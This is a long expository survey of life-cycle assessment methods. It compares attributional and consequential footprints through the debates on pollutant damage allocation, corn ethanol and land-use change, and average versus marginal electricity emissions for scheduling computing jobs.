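Huijbregts, Hellweg and Hertwich (2021), in *Theory without practice*, replied with two formulas. The first sets one pollutant's concentration to zero, leaves the other unchanged, and divides the avoided damage by the original concentration. In Heijungs's case this assigns damage of 0.28 to P and 0.15 to Q, which add up to 0.43, less than half of the total. They conceded that the first formula is not perfect, but said that an LCA is meant to evaluate the emissions of a functional unit, not to reconstruct all the damage in a region.

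Their second formula scales both results up by the same factor so that they add up to the total, which gives 0.59 and 0.32. So at least one explicit formula passes Heijungs's test. The table compares it with other ways of dividing the same damage.

| Way of dividing the damage | P | Q | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First formula: remove one pollutant | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| Second formula: scale up to the total | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.91 |
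| Half each | 0.456 | 0.456 | 0.91 |
| Count P first, then Q | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Count Q first, then P | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.91 |

Cost-sharing formulas such as the Shapley value also give a single division (here 0.52 and 0.39). The Shapley value averages the amount each cause adds over every order in which the causes could be counted. But these formulas rely on a principle of fairness that doesn't come from the toxicology.

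Huijbregts and colleagues also argued that choosing between their two formulas makes little practical difference. They applied both to nitrate and phosphorus in European lakes and streams, using average monitoring data from 2011 for lakes in 35 river basins and streams in 57. The two results always differed by less than a factor of 1.5, which they considered unimportant compared with the other uncertainties.

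This is good evidence for those waters, but generalizing from it would be risky. In Heijungs's own example the formulas differ by a factor of 2.1. The gap grows with the overlap between the two pollutants' damage. If each alone would remove 10% of species, the formulas differ by 6%. If each would remove half, they differ by a factor of 1.5, and if each would remove 90%, by a factor of 5.5. With both pollutants at 90%, 99% of the species are gone, yet removing either pollutant would bring back only 9%, so the first formula gives both low scores. Averages were originally proposed because badly polluted water got such low scores.

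Heijungs (2021), in *Practice without theory*, objected that his opponents had turned his condition that the parts equal the total into an approximation. He also questioned the precedent from land-use work that they had cited for their second formula. Neither complaint shows that the second formula is wrong. A better objection is that other formulas add up equally well, so Heijungs still seems right that the division involves a choice.

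Huijbregts and colleagues concluded that the debate has no winners or losers. They said that for most pollutants nobody has the data to calculate either a marginal or an average factor. Practitioners extrapolate along a straight line instead, which Huijbregts and colleagues call an admission of ignorance about the true curve and the background pollution. A straight line makes the marginal and average factors identical, so in much of everyday practice the question does not arise.

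### Can a credit for by-products add up?

Additivity also determines whether attributional studies may use system expansion, the method, described in the first section, of giving credit for displaced products. LCA practitioners also call this method substitution, and many consider it consequential because it depends on emissions that never happened.

Brander and Wylie seemed to confirm this in 2011 with an example of a plant that makes ethanol from wheat and sells the leftover grains. When they subtracted a credit from the ethanol's footprint, the footprints of the two products no longer summed to the plant's net emissions. Provost-Savard and Majeau-Bettez traced the gap to the assumption that the leftover grains had a footprint of zero. This counted the benefit of displacing another product twice, because the ethanol had already received credit for it.

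They correct this by giving the by-product the burden of whatever it displaces. Their example is a small wood-fired plant that emits 62 g of CO2-equivalent per megajoule (MJ) of energy. Each MJ consists of 0.21 MJ of electricity and 0.79 MJ of heat. The heat displaces heat from natural gas, at 72 g per MJ, so the credit is 57 g. That leaves 5 g for the electricity, or about 24 g per MJ of electricity. If the heat counted as burden-free, 57 of the 62 g would be missing from the accounts, so the heat is assigned the 72 g per MJ of the gas heat it replaces.

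The same mistake is easy to make with recycling. A manufacturer can treat the recycled metal it buys as free of burden, or claim a credit for the new metal that its scrap will later replace. Doing both counts the benefit of recycling twice.

The correction works only if one product determines how much the plant produces, as Provost-Savard and Majeau-Bettez assume electricity does here. If an analyst treats electricity as the main product in one study and heat as the main product in another, the results won't add up, as Heijungs warned in 1997. The plant must also produce the two in a roughly fixed ratio, and the by-product must have a competitor it can displace.

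They also argue that the displaced heat should be modelled with marginal data, even in an attributional study. If the town also gets some heat from landfill gas, and the landfill can't supply any more, then the wood-fired plant can't have displaced landfill heat. Averaging landfill heat into the credit would imply that without the plant the town would be using gas that doesn't exist. The rest of the study still uses average data.

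The total stays the same whatever the analyst assumes about displacement, but the shares can change a lot. If the displaced heat had emitted 100 g per MJ, the heat from the plant would be assigned 79 g and the electricity minus 17 g. These still sum to 62 g, although a negative share of a total is odd.

Finnveden and colleagues also accept substitution in attributional studies, but for a different reason: they think the 100% rule is not valid in general. They add that substitution could conflict with the rule in the special cases where it does hold, such as when a company accounts for all its own products. Under Provost-Savard and Majeau-Bettez's method, the company can avoid this conflict if it subtracts the displaced burden from the main product and also records it against the by-product.

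## Which kind of footprint should guide a decision?

A manufacturer whose products' footprints add up to its total emissions may still not know whether selling more of one product would raise or lower global emissions. Governments ran into this problem with biofuels. In the mid-2000s, most life-cycle studies found that corn ethanol was modestly better for the climate than petrol. In 2005 the United States began requiring fuel suppliers to blend in biofuels, and in 2007 it greatly expanded this requirement, the Renewable Fuel Standard. Early the next year, Searchinger, Heimlich and colleagues (2008) concluded in *Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases* that corn ethanol nearly doubled emissions.

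### How counting land reversed the result

The table gives their comparison in grams of CO2-equivalent per megajoule (MJ) of fuel. The totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.

| Stage | Petrol | Corn ethanol | Corn ethanol with land-use change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing the crude oil or corn | 4 | 24 | 24 |
| Refining | 15 | 40 | 40 |
| Burning the fuel | 72 | 71 | 71 |
| Carbon the crop absorbed | 0 | −62 | −62 |
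| Clearing new cropland | not counted | not counted | 104 |
| Total | 92 | 74 | 177 |

The first two columns come from GREET, a life-cycle model from Argonne National Laboratory. Producing ethanol emits more than producing petrol, and burning it emits about as much. Ethanol's 20% advantage comes entirely from the carbon the corn took out of the air as it grew.

An attributional study traces the ethanol back to a cornfield. If farmers cleared that field a century ago, the clearing adds nothing to the footprint, because it wasn't done for this ethanol. Searchinger and colleagues called such accounting one-sided, because the field was already in use, usually for growing animal feed. When the corn goes to a distillery instead, feed prices rise, and farmers elsewhere plough up forest and grassland to grow replacement feed, which is called indirect land-use change. No material flows from the newly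 cleared land to the ethanol, so a study that follows the supply chain leaves out this clearing.

Searchinger and colleagues used a worldwide agricultural model to estimate how much land farmers would clear if the US produced 56 billion litres more corn ethanol in 2016 than expected. In the model, the extra ethanol diverted the corn from 12.8 million hectares. A by-product of distilling replaced about a third of the lost feed, and higher prices led people to eat slightly less meat. But US corn exports fell by 62%, and the farmers abroad who made up the difference generally needed more land per tonne. In total, farmers brought 10.8 million hectares of new cropland into use, including 2.8 million in Brazil and 2.2 million in the US.

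Clearing a hectare released 351 t on average, or about 3.8 billion t in total. Spread over 30 years of production at 56 billion litres a year, that is roughly 2.3 kg per litre, or the 104 g per MJ in the table. Ethanol's yearly saving would take 167 years to offset this release. The 30-year period is a choice, but even over 100 years the land would add 31 g per MJ, and ethanol's emissions would still be about 14% higher than petrol's.

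Searchinger and colleagues also tried a case much more favourable to ethanol, in which higher yields supplied a fifth of the replacement grain, clearing land released half as much carbon, and ethanol cut emissions by 40% before counting land. Ethanol would still take 34 years to offset the emissions from clearing land. Brazilian sugarcane ethanol would take 4 years if the cane replaced only tropical pasture, but could take 45 if the displaced ranchers then cleared rainforest for their cattle.

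Part of ethanol's effect on food also lowers its calculated footprint. In the model, world meat consumption fell by 0.9%, which lowered emissions, and about half of the fall in meat and dairy consumption came from poorer diets in developing countries. The calculation counts this as a saving, though Searchinger and colleagues said it was probably not a desirable one.

### Later estimates

Later models gave much lower estimates of emissions from land-use change. *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard* (Lark, Hendricks and colleagues, 2022) lists three official estimates of corn ethanol's footprint that include these emissions. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had projected 26 g per MJ from land-use change for 2022, California's fuel standard used 20 g, and GREET by then included 7 g. All three estimates put corn ethanol's total footprint well below petrol's.

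They also agree fairly closely about everything except land-use change. Leaving that out, they put ethanol at 46 to 51 g per MJ, against 93 g for petrol. So ethanol is worse than petrol only if land-use change adds more than about 42 to 47 g.

Lark and colleagues estimated the fuel standard's actual effect on US farmland between 2008 and 2016. They compared observed prices and land use with a reconstruction of what would have happened under the smaller 2005 requirement. Expanding the requirement added 20.8 billion litres of ethanol a year and raised corn prices by about 31%. It also left the US with 2.1 million more hectares of cropland than it would otherwise have had. These changes caused emissions of 38.7 g per MJ within the US, of which 9 g was nitrous oxide from extra fertilizer. In the table, the 38.7 g figure replaces each official estimate for US land.

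| Model | Land-use change in the model | Ethanol against petrol | With the figure from Lark and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | 26 g | −21% | +24% |
| California | 20 g | −24% | +12% |
| GREET | 7 g | −42% | −3% |

Lark and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound because their estimate leaves out land abroad. They also call for a full reanalysis instead of inserting one team's number into another team's model. Adding the new US figure to EPA's old international one, for example, may count some land twice, because if American farmers replaced more of the grain than EPA expected, foreign farmers probably replaced less.

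The US Department of Agriculture disputed the carbon figure itself. According to USDA's *Review of Recent PNAS Publication on GHG Impacts of Corn Ethanol* (2022), most of the converted land came from a federal programme that pays farmers to keep fields under grass for 10 to 15 years, and such land can't lose more carbon than it gained in that time. The estimate by Lark and colleagues implies a gain of 4.85 t per acre per year over 15 years, while USDA's model uses about 0.4 t. USDA concedes that some land had been under grass for longer, but even over 30 years the estimate would require a gain of 2.4 t per acre per year. USDA also cites a criticism by Taheripour and colleagues that the comparison with EPA's figures counts the nitrous oxide twice.

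If USDA is right that the carbon loss should be a tenth as large, ethanol's emissions in EPA's model are 4% below petrol's, or 14% below if the nitrous oxide is also removed. Both fall short of the 20% saving that the fuel standard requires. With the same correction, ethanol's emissions in GREET are about 32% below petrol's. Most of the remaining disagreement is about emissions from land outside the US, which are 30 g per MJ in EPA's model and 5 g in GREET.

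### The case against attributional figures

Plevin, Delucchi and Creutzig (2014) drew a general lesson from biofuels and made it their title: *Using Attributional Life Cycle Assessment to Estimate Climate-Change Mitigation Benefits Misleads Policy Makers*. An attributional study that finds 74 g for ethanol and 92 g for petrol reports that ethanol cuts emissions by 20%. They object to policy makers reading this as a forecast that replacing petrol with ethanol will remove 20% of the petrol's emissions.

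But the study only compares two footprints. The forecast also assumes that each MJ of ethanol displaces a full MJ of petrol, that nothing outside the two supply chains changes, and that the figures per MJ hold at the scale of the policy. Land-use change violates the second assumption. The first can also fail, because adding ethanol to the market tends to make fuel cheaper, so people use more of it.

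Suppose a mandate adds 100 MJ of ethanol, which emits 7,400 g, and this displaces 70 MJ of petrol, which would have emitted 6,440 g. Emissions rise by 960 g, even if nobody clears any land. With these footprints, ethanol lowers emissions only if each MJ displaces more than about 0.8 MJ of petrol. An attributional study does not measure whether it does.

Plevin and colleagues consider consequential assessment conceptually superior. Its results depend on the scenario, though, and they accept that even the best practical studies can't give definitive estimates of what will happen. They recommend it for finding policies that hold up under a range of assumptions.

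### What the critics answered

Sangwon Suh and Yi Yang replied in *On the uncanny capabilities of consequential LCA* (2014) that Plevin and colleagues had unfairly compared an idealized consequential study, one that captures everything a decision changes, with the attributional studies that people actually publish. Real consequential studies also leave things out and rely on doubtful assumptions. Suh and Yang also objected to classifying every LCA as either attributional or consequential, since many mix elements of both.

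The biofuel estimates support their first point. Estimates of emissions from land-use change for the same fuel range from 7 g to 104 g per MJ, while the attributional difference between ethanol and petrol was only 18 g, so a government that asked for a consequential study could have received almost any answer it wanted. Still, leaving land out of the calculation treats its emissions as zero, which is lower than every one of these estimates. The uncertainty is a reason to show the range, and perhaps to prefer fuels made from waste, which need no land.

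Bruce Dale and Seungdo Kim (2014) put their objection as a question: *Can the predictions of consequential life cycle assessment be tested in the real world?* Estimates of indirect effects are hard to test because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. If Brazil clears less forest than a model predicted, the modeller can always say that it would have cleared even less without ethanol. By contrast, the fuel a distillery burns can be checked against its gas bill.

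Consequential predictions can be partly tested, though. Searchinger and colleagues predicted that 56 billion litres of ethanol would lead to 2.2 million hectares of new US cropland, and Lark and colleagues later estimated 2.1 million hectares from 20.8 billion litres. That is about two and a half times as much land per litre as predicted, but each converted hectare released about 181 t, roughly half the worldwide average that Searchinger and colleagues used. The comparison is weaker than a laboratory test because Lark and colleagues also had to estimate what would have happened anyway. Their 95% confidence interval for the rise in corn prices runs from 5% to 70%. Attributional results can't be fully tested either. A gas bill can confirm the distillery's total emissions, but no observation could confirm how to divide them between the ethanol and the animal feed it also sells.

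The same exchange includes two other letters: Hertwich (2014), *Understanding the Climate Mitigation Benefits of Product Systems*, and Brandão, Clift and colleagues (2014), *The Use of Life Cycle Assessment in the Support of Robust (Climate) Policy Making*. In this exchange, defenders of attributional work stress that it has uses besides forecasting. Tillman had made a similar case in 2000. According to *Coupling attributional and consequential LCA*, she thought attributional studies could help with the "identification of improvement possibilities".

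A distillery manager, for example, can see from the first table that refining emits 40 g per MJ and growing the corn emits 24 g, so the boilers are a good place to start cutting emissions. The 104 g for land doesn't help in choosing a boiler. It is also the same for every litre of corn ethanol, so it doesn't change which of two distilleries looks cleaner. The land figure matters when somebody decides how much corn ethanol to make or compares it with another fuel.

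Ekvall adds that an assessment has to be cheap enough to carry out, clear enough to persuade people, and hard to manipulate. He judges consequential assessment more accurate but thinks attributional assessment has other advantages, and that the analyst should choose between them after talking to the client. Others want a footprint to assign responsibility, which is a different purpose from predicting an outcome.

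Attributional and consequential studies can both use data from the recent past. An attributional study uses observed average behaviour, and a consequential one uses observed changes at the margin. So Weidema (2016), in *Consequential LCA is not scenario modelling*, rejected the common defence of averages that a consequential study has to forecast the future and is therefore less certain. If the decision lies far in the future, both kinds of study need a forecast, and projecting the wrong quantity precisely does not make it more useful than a rough estimate of the marginal change.

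On the first section's example grid, the average was 200 g per kWh and the marginal figure was 500 g. An analyst who uses the average, even one accurate to within 5 g, will misjudge the emissions a household avoids by switching off its lights far more than an analyst who puts the marginal figure between 400 g and 600 g. A precise figure isn't much use if it measures something else. Weidema's reply is less convincing about the data, because people can observe a change in cropland but have to infer how much of it ethanol caused.

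### What the fuel rules count

US policy now treats indirect land-use change in two incompatible ways. EPA counted it when deciding that corn ethanol met the fuel standard's 20% threshold. EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026) sets the required volumes for 2026 and 2027. These keep an implied requirement of 15 billion gallons a year for conventional biofuel, mostly corn ethanol, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *EPA Boosts Biofuel Mandates In Final Renewable Fuel Standard Rule For 2026-2027* (2026).

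The federal tax credit for clean fuel, known as 45Z, goes to fuels that emit no more than 50 kg per million British thermal units, about 47 g per MJ, and it grows as a fuel's emissions score falls. For fuel produced after 31 December 2025, the score must exclude indirect land-use change, according to the IRS's *Section 45Z Clean Fuel Production Credit; Emissions Rates* (2026). Suppose a fuel scores 45 kg, including 5 kg for indirect land-use change. Excluding the 5 kg moves the score from 10% below the limit to 20% below, which doubles the credit without any change in farming.

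The same credit does count indirect effects for fuel made from manure. If a farm used to store its manure in an open lagoon, the producer can subtract the methane that the lagoon would have released, and the score can fall below zero. So Congress has kept a consequential calculation that lowers a fuel's score but removed one that raises other fuels' scores. A new farm could exploit the manure calculation by starting with the most polluting kind of storage to claim a larger saving, so the IRS is withholding farm-specific figures from new farms for now.

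CORSIA, the United Nations aviation agency's offsetting scheme, adds a modelled value for land-use change to the footprints of crop-based jet fuels. The US credit accepts CORSIA's method for aviation fuel, but from 2026 producers have to exclude indirect land-use change, so the same jet fuel can have two official scores. The European Union also leaves indirect land-use change out of a fuel's score. Instead, it caps how much fuel from food and feed crops can count towards its renewable targets, and is phasing out the fuels with the highest risk of indirect land-use change by 2030.

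The European approach has the advantage of acting on the quantity of biofuel, which drives the clearing. Searchinger and colleagues warned in 2008 that banning biofuels grown on freshly cleared land wouldn't help much. Distilleries would comply by buying from old fields, and farmers would plough up new land for the displaced food crops.

### How large is a large decision?

The European Commission's research centre tried to settle the choice of method by the size of the change a decision causes. Its *International Reference Life Cycle Data System (ILCD) Handbook* (2010) treats a change as large if it exceeds 5% of existing production capacity or the capacity the industry replaces in a normal year, whichever is lower. If plants last 25 years, the industry replaces 4% of them a year, so the threshold is 4%. If they last ten years, it replaces 10%, so the 5% limit applies. The handbook's reasoning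 is that a smaller change would not, on its own, cause anyone to build or close a plant.

Below the threshold, the handbook recommends attributional modelling with average data. Above it, the handbook recommends marginal data for the processes that the decision changes. Ekvall, Azapagic, Finnveden and colleagues (2016), in *Attributional and consequential LCA in the ILCD handbook*, found this guidance inconsistent with itself and with much previous research, and asked for a revision. The handbook describes consequential modelling as the way to find out what a decision changes, but recommends attributional modelling for most decisions. It also recommends marginal data for large changes, although marginal data describe small changes and large ones need the incremental factors described earlier.

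Taken literally, the rule gives the wrong figure for both small and large cuts on the example grid. A household that cuts 10 of the 1,000 kWh is well below the 5% threshold, so it counts as saving the average 200 g per kWh when it really saves 500 g. Users who together cut 500 kWh are far above the threshold, so they count as saving the marginal 500 g per kWh when they really save 400 g. A fixed threshold also misses large changes made up of small ones. If ten companies each add 1% to demand, each addition counts as small, even though together they add 10%.

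Ekvall gives a better test in his own chapter, where he calls a change marginal if the burden follows a straight line over the range of the change, however wide. On the example grid, users can cut up to 400 kWh, or 40% of the total, and every kWh still saves 500 g. For corn ethanol, Searchinger and colleagues reran their model with 30.6 billion litres instead of 56 billion, and land-use change per MJ was only 10% lower. That is fairly close to a straight line, so a marginal figure would be a reasonable guide for a distillery and a rough one even for a national mandate. They warned that much larger increases could behave differently.

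So the size of the unit is a poor guide to which footprint to use. A driver filling a tank, an investor planning a distillery and Congress writing a mandate can all measure ethanol in litres, but they need different figures. The driver needs the expected effect of 50 litres, and the investor needs the effect of a plant over its lifetime. Congress needs the effect of tens of billions of litres, which it can't safely get by multiplying the driver's figure. A regulator who sets a score per litre is also making a large decision, because every producer will respond to it.

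The direction of the decision can matter too. Lark and colleagues expect that raising the mandate would push up crop prices and lead to more land being cleared, but that lowering it may have less effect, since the distilleries already exist and their owners would want to keep running them. If so, the footprint of introducing the mandate would overstate the benefit of repealing it.

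## Can marginal effects be measured?

Nobody can observe what farmers would have planted without corn ethanol. The marginal carbon intensity of electricity is also an estimate, even though grid operators meter large power stations continuously and some source must supply every extra kWh. The firms that supply carbon data disagree about whether these estimates are good enough to use.

### Which power plant responds?

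Grid operators generally call on power plants in order of running cost, cheapest first, until supply meets demand. Wind and solar farms burn no fuel, so they come first. Coal and gas come later, in an order that depends on fuel prices. The last plant called on is the marginal one, and it produces slightly more when somebody switches on a machine.

Suppose a grid has 300 MW of wind, 400 MW of coal power costing $25 per MWh to run, and 500 MW of gas power costing $40. Coal emits 1,000 g of CO2 per kWh and gas emits 450 g. The table shows an hour at night and an hour in the evening.

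| | Night | Evening |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | 600 MWh | 900 MWh |
| Wind | 300 MWh | 300 MWh |
| Coal | 300 MWh | 400 MWh |
| Gas | 0 | 200 MWh |
| Average intensity | 500 g per kWh | 544 g per kWh |
| Marginal intensity | 1,000 g per kWh | 450 g per kWh |

If a data centre moves a 1 kWh job from evening to night, its average share falls by 44 g. But total emissions rise by 550 g, because a gas plant produces 1 kWh less in the evening and a coal plant produces 1 kWh more at night.

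The marginal plant is much harder to identify on a real grid. A transmission line may be full, so power from the cheapest spare plant can't reach the customer. Coal plants take hours to change their output, and some plants run at part load as a reserve. Wiesner and Kao (2025), in *Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity*, add that markets and many separate decisions also affect the outcome, and consider it virtually impossible to pinpoint which generator responds to a small change. The operator knows what each plant produced, but has no record of what each would have produced if demand had been 1 kWh lower.

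### Calculating the average and estimating the margin

Calculating average intensity doesn't require knowing what would have happened otherwise. In *Let's Wait Awhile*, Wiesner, Behnke and colleagues (2021) multiply the output of each energy source by its emissions per kWh, do the same for imports, and divide total emissions by all the electricity generated and imported. Suppose the first section's example grid, which generates 1,000 kWh and emits 200 kg, also imports 250 kWh at 400 g per kWh. The imports add 100 kg, so the average becomes 300 kg divided by 1,250 kWh, or 240 g per kWh.

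This too is only partly a measurement, because these meters record kWh and analysts take the emissions per kWh from the literature. For coal, Wiesner and colleagues used 1,001 g per kWh, while Wiesner and Kao cite 820 g. Both are life-cycle figures from reviews by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. But anyone can check the arithmetic, and two analysts who use the same inputs will get the same answer.

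Many researchers estimate marginal emissions rates by regression. They fit a line to hourly records of generation and emissions. The slope of the line is the marginal rate, the change in emissions per unit change in generation. *Marginal Emissions Factors for the US Electricity System* (2012) presents the first systematic calculation of these rates for the United States, based on hourly data from 2006 to 2011, with separate rates for each region and for CO2, nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide. In *Spatial and Temporal Heterogeneity of Marginal Emissions*, Graff Zivin, Kotchen and Mansur (2012) estimated rates by location and time of day and found that some were more than three times as high as others.

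A straight line blends different margins. On the grid in the table, emissions are 300 t in the night hour and 490 t in the evening hour. The extra 190 t for 300 MWh of extra demand gives a slope of 633 g per kWh. No plant on that grid emits 633 g per kWh, so the figure is wrong for a job at either hour. Analysts can fit separate lines for different hours and seasons, but each line is then fitted to less data.

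Other things change along with demand. If the wind drops in the evening and the wind farms supply only 200 MWh, gas has to supply 300 MWh and emissions reach 535 t. The drop in wind raises the slope to 783 g, and an analyst who doesn't control for wind will attribute the increase to demand.

The main alternative is a dispatch model, a computer simulation of the grid's plants, costs and power lines. The analyst runs it with and without the extra demand and subtracts one result from the other. The difference is a direct estimate of the marginal effect, and the method also works for grids that don't exist yet. Its accuracy depends on how well the model represents the behavior of operators and traders.

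WattTime, a major provider of marginal data, publishes an estimate for each grid region every five minutes. *CATS* (Chen and Zong, 2026) uses WattTime's data to simulate AI data centres, and describes an empirical model that takes in the fuel mix, imports, exports and renewable output. WattTime concedes that "marginal emissions are not directly measurable" and that it can be hard to tell which models are closer to the truth (quoted in Wiesner and Kao).

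WattTime's main counterpart is Electricity Maps, which supplies average intensity and has discontinued its marginal signal. According to *A Systematic Evaluation of the Potential of Carbon-Aware Execution for Scientific Workflows* (West, Moawad and colleagues, 2025), Electricity Maps reports forecast errors of 10–15% and WattTime reports 1–9%. WattTime's lower error doesn't mean its marginal figures are more accurate, because nobody can observe the true marginal rate. WattTime can only compare its forecasts with estimates, and a model can predict its own later estimates very well even if those estimates are wrong.

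### Why the US margin did not get cleaner

The average carbon intensity of US electricity fell during the 2010s. But *Why marginal CO2 emissions are not decreasing for US electricity* (Holland, Kotchen and colleagues, 2022) estimated marginal emissions by region, hour and year and found that they had not fallen. Co-author Andrew Yates told the trade publication Utility Dive that coal substituted for gas in marginal hours more often in 2019 than in 2010. The same extra demand therefore caused slightly more emissions in 2019 than in 2010, although total emissions were no higher.

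The grid in the table shows how this can happen. Suppose the running cost of gas falls from $40 to $20, so operators use gas before coal. At night, wind and gas meet all the demand, and average intensity falls from 500 g to 225 g. In the evening, the gas plants run at full capacity and coal supplies only the last 100 MWh, so the average falls from 544 g to 361 g. But going from the night hour to the evening hour still takes another 200 MWh of gas and 100 MWh of coal, so the regression slope remains 633 g.

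The fuel order can also change back. In 2021, high gas prices were associated with more coal use, and Utility Dive reports that Yates and others attributed the increase in marginal coal use to market conditions after the pandemic.

Holland and colleagues applied their estimates to the Biden administration's target for electric vehicles in 2030. Their marginal rate for 2019 was 591 g per kWh. Gagnon, Bistline and colleagues (2022), in *Short-run marginal emission rates omit important impacts of electric-sector interventions*, replied that the same policy would add only 286–336 g per kWh. They objected that Holland's team had kept the power plants fixed, although millions of new cars would lead companies to build more. They didn't dispute using marginal rates for such a question.

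### When new demand lasts

The short-run margin is the response of existing plants to a change in demand. The long-run margin also includes plants that companies build or close because of that change.

Suppose a data centre opens on the first section's hydro-and-gas grid and draws the same power for 20 years. For the first five years, existing gas plants supply it at 500 g per kWh. A developer then builds a wind farm that covers 70% of the data centre's demand, and the gas plants cover the rest, so each kWh now adds 150 g. Over the 20 years, the data centre adds an average of about 238 g per kWh. If local rules prevent new wind farms and the developer instead builds an efficient gas plant that emits 400 g per kWh, the 20-year average is 425 g. On opening day, the grid's average was 200 g and its short-run marginal rate was 500 g in both cases, so neither figure could have been used to predict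 which outcome would follow.

Policy can make new clean plants more likely. Gagnon and colleagues note that 31 US states and the District of Columbia require some share of electricity to come from clean sources. If the share is 40%, suppliers need 40 kWh of clean power for every 100 kWh of new demand, and often have to build new plants to provide it.

Gagnon and Cole (2022), in *Planning for the evolution of the electric grid*, tested how well the different rates predict the effect of lasting demand. They used ReEDS, a model from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory that projects which plants companies will build and retire. They first projected the US grid without any new demand. Then they added 31 different loads, one at a time, each starting in 2024 and lasting 20 years. Some loads used power mainly by day and others mainly by night. They treated the change from the original projection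 as each load's "observed" effect and compared it with the predictions.

Long-run marginal rates were typically off by 131 g per kWh, average rates by 201 g and short-run marginal rates by 476 g. (These are root-mean-square errors, which give large misses more weight.) The short-run rate was too high for all 31 loads, partly because it described only the grid of 2024, while the projected grid got cleaner over time. But when Gagnon and Cole recalculated the other two rates from the same 20-year projection, the errors were still 174 g for the average rate and 376 g for the short-run rate.

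The average rate predicted the consequences of a decision more accurately than the short-run marginal rate did, but Gagnon and Cole attribute this to luck. Using the average meant assuming that existing hydro and nuclear plants would supply part of the new demand, which they wouldn't, and it also meant underestimating new wind and solar. These two errors roughly cancelled out, but Gagnon and Cole warn that they might not in another country, state or year.

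The average also wrongly favoured loads at night, when hydro and nuclear supply a larger share of electricity. In the projection, daytime loads generally caused lower emissions because they led to more solar farms. One of the 31 loads even reduced emissions. This can happen if, for example, 60 kWh of new afternoon demand a day makes it worthwhile to build a solar farm that produces 75 kWh, because the other 15 kWh can displace gas. If gas emits 500 g per kWh, that saves 7.5 kg a day, or 125 g for each kWh of new demand.

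Both the long-run rates and the "observed" effects in this test come from ReEDS, so the results show that the rates are a good shortcut for running the full model, but not that ReEDS correctly predicts what American power companies will build. Compared with the full model, the rates were too high for mostly daytime loads and too low for mostly night-time ones. New night-time demand often wasn't enough by itself to justify another wind farm.

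Gagnon and Cole suggest that demand lasting about five years is probably enough for the long-run rate to apply in most of the US, given how far ahead utilities plan. *Greenhouse Gas Reductions Driven by Vehicle Electrification* makes the same comparison for electric cars, which last about 15 years.

Assessing a single machine can require both long-run and short-run marginal rates. A plant that captures CO2 from the air may run for decades, which calls for the long-run rate, but it may also vary its power use from day to day, which calls for the short-run rate. *Energy Emissions Accounting Methods Can Determine Whether Direct Air Capture with Storage Achieves Net Removal* therefore applies both. Suppose such a plant uses 2,000 kWh to capture a tonne of CO2. At Holland's short-run rate of 591 g per kWh, its electricity causes 1.18 t of emissions, more than the plant captures. At 336 g per kWh,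 the top of the long-run range from Gagnon and colleagues, its electricity causes 0.67 t, so the plant removes a net third of a tonne.

Researchers haven't agreed on which rate to use for electric vehicles either. *Corridor-Level Impacts of Battery-Electric Heavy-Duty Trucks and the Effects of Policy*, which uses marginal rates, describes the debate as unsettled and cites an argument that average generation suits electric trucks better because they change demand for the long term. That argument is right about the time horizon, but average generation is a good approximation only if the new demand leads to the same mix of plants the grid already has.

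### What happens when computing jobs move?

Many computing jobs can wait a few hours or run somewhere else, so they are a good test of whether the choice of signal matters. Because moving a job changes electricity demand only temporarily, the short-run margin is the relevant one. But Google's system for delaying flexible work, described in *Carbon-Aware Computing for Datacenters* (2021), uses forecasts of average intensity from Tomorrow, now called Electricity Maps.

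West and colleagues studied seven scientific workflows (long chains of computing tasks) in genome analysis, astronomy and Earth observation. They estimated the emissions from each run using average data from Electricity Maps and marginal data from WattTime. The marginal estimates were 1.4 to 4.7 times the average ones. For one genome workflow, the estimate was 4.3 kg with average data and 15.0 kg with marginal data.

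Average and marginal signals also lead to different conclusions about when to run a workflow. Two of the workflows ran on the same type of cluster in Germany at different times. Calculated with average data, their emissions were 551 g and 261 g per kWh, so choosing the right time appears to halve emissions. With marginal data, they were 774 g and 770 g, probably because a fossil-fuel plant was responding to demand on both occasions, however much wind power was on the grid.

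West and colleagues then moved the start of each workflow by up to 24 or 96 hours to find the lowest-carbon time. Using average data for Great Britain, they found savings of 34% with the 24-hour window and 43.5% with the 96-hour window. They found almost no savings in South Africa, where coal dominates at all hours.

The savings were more erratic with marginal data. In California, moving a whole workflow by up to 24 hours saved little or nothing, but the 96-hour window sometimes saved a lot. In Texas, the reduction exceeded 90% in May. The big savings came from short periods when the marginal rate was close to zero, probably because the grid had more wind or solar power than it could use. Operators then turn down wind and solar farms, which is called curtailment, and a job that uses power they would otherwise have curtailed adds no emissions.

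Allowing workflows to pause and resume increased the savings in California. With average data and a 96-hour window, savings were up to 80% throughout the year. With marginal data, they exceeded 70% from February to June and in October, but July to September had fewer clean periods. In Germany, marginal data showed little benefit in most months and a reduction of about 45% in May.

These percentages are hard to compare because each signal is used both to schedule jobs and to measure the savings. A schedule that follows average intensity will score well on average intensity. On the grid in the table, moving a job from evening to night would count as an 8% saving by that measure, even though total emissions go up.

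West and colleagues also assumed perfect forecasts and unlimited spare computers, so they present their savings as upper bounds. They tested forecast errors only with average data in Great Britain, where a 15% error reduced the savings by 2 percentage points for the 24-hour window and 4.3 points for the 96-hour window. The loss is probably larger with marginal data. In northern Texas, the average rate followed a similar pattern on two January days a week apart, but the marginal rate followed a completely different pattern on each day.

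Chen and Zong asked how much AI data centres could reduce emissions by moving tasks to other places or times. Their simulator sends 600,000 AI tasks, mostly text generation, to 260 graphics processors (GPUs) split equally among four US grid regions. It uses WattTime's marginal emissions rates for one day in April 2024.

| Scheduling rule | Emissions | Change from fastest |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest processor in the task's own region | 251 lb | |
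| Lowest-carbon processor in the same region | 215 lb | −14.7% |
| Delay the task within the same region | 211 lb | −16.1% |
| Move the task to another region | 155 lb | −38.4% |

Almost all of the 16.1% saving for delaying tasks comes from choosing more efficient processors, which doesn't require any delay. Delaying saves just 1.7% compared with the lowest-carbon rule in the second row. The scheduler delayed only 0.4% of tasks, since most had to finish within minutes. But 3.3% of all tasks missed their deadlines, mainly because the delayed ones went ahead of others in the queue.

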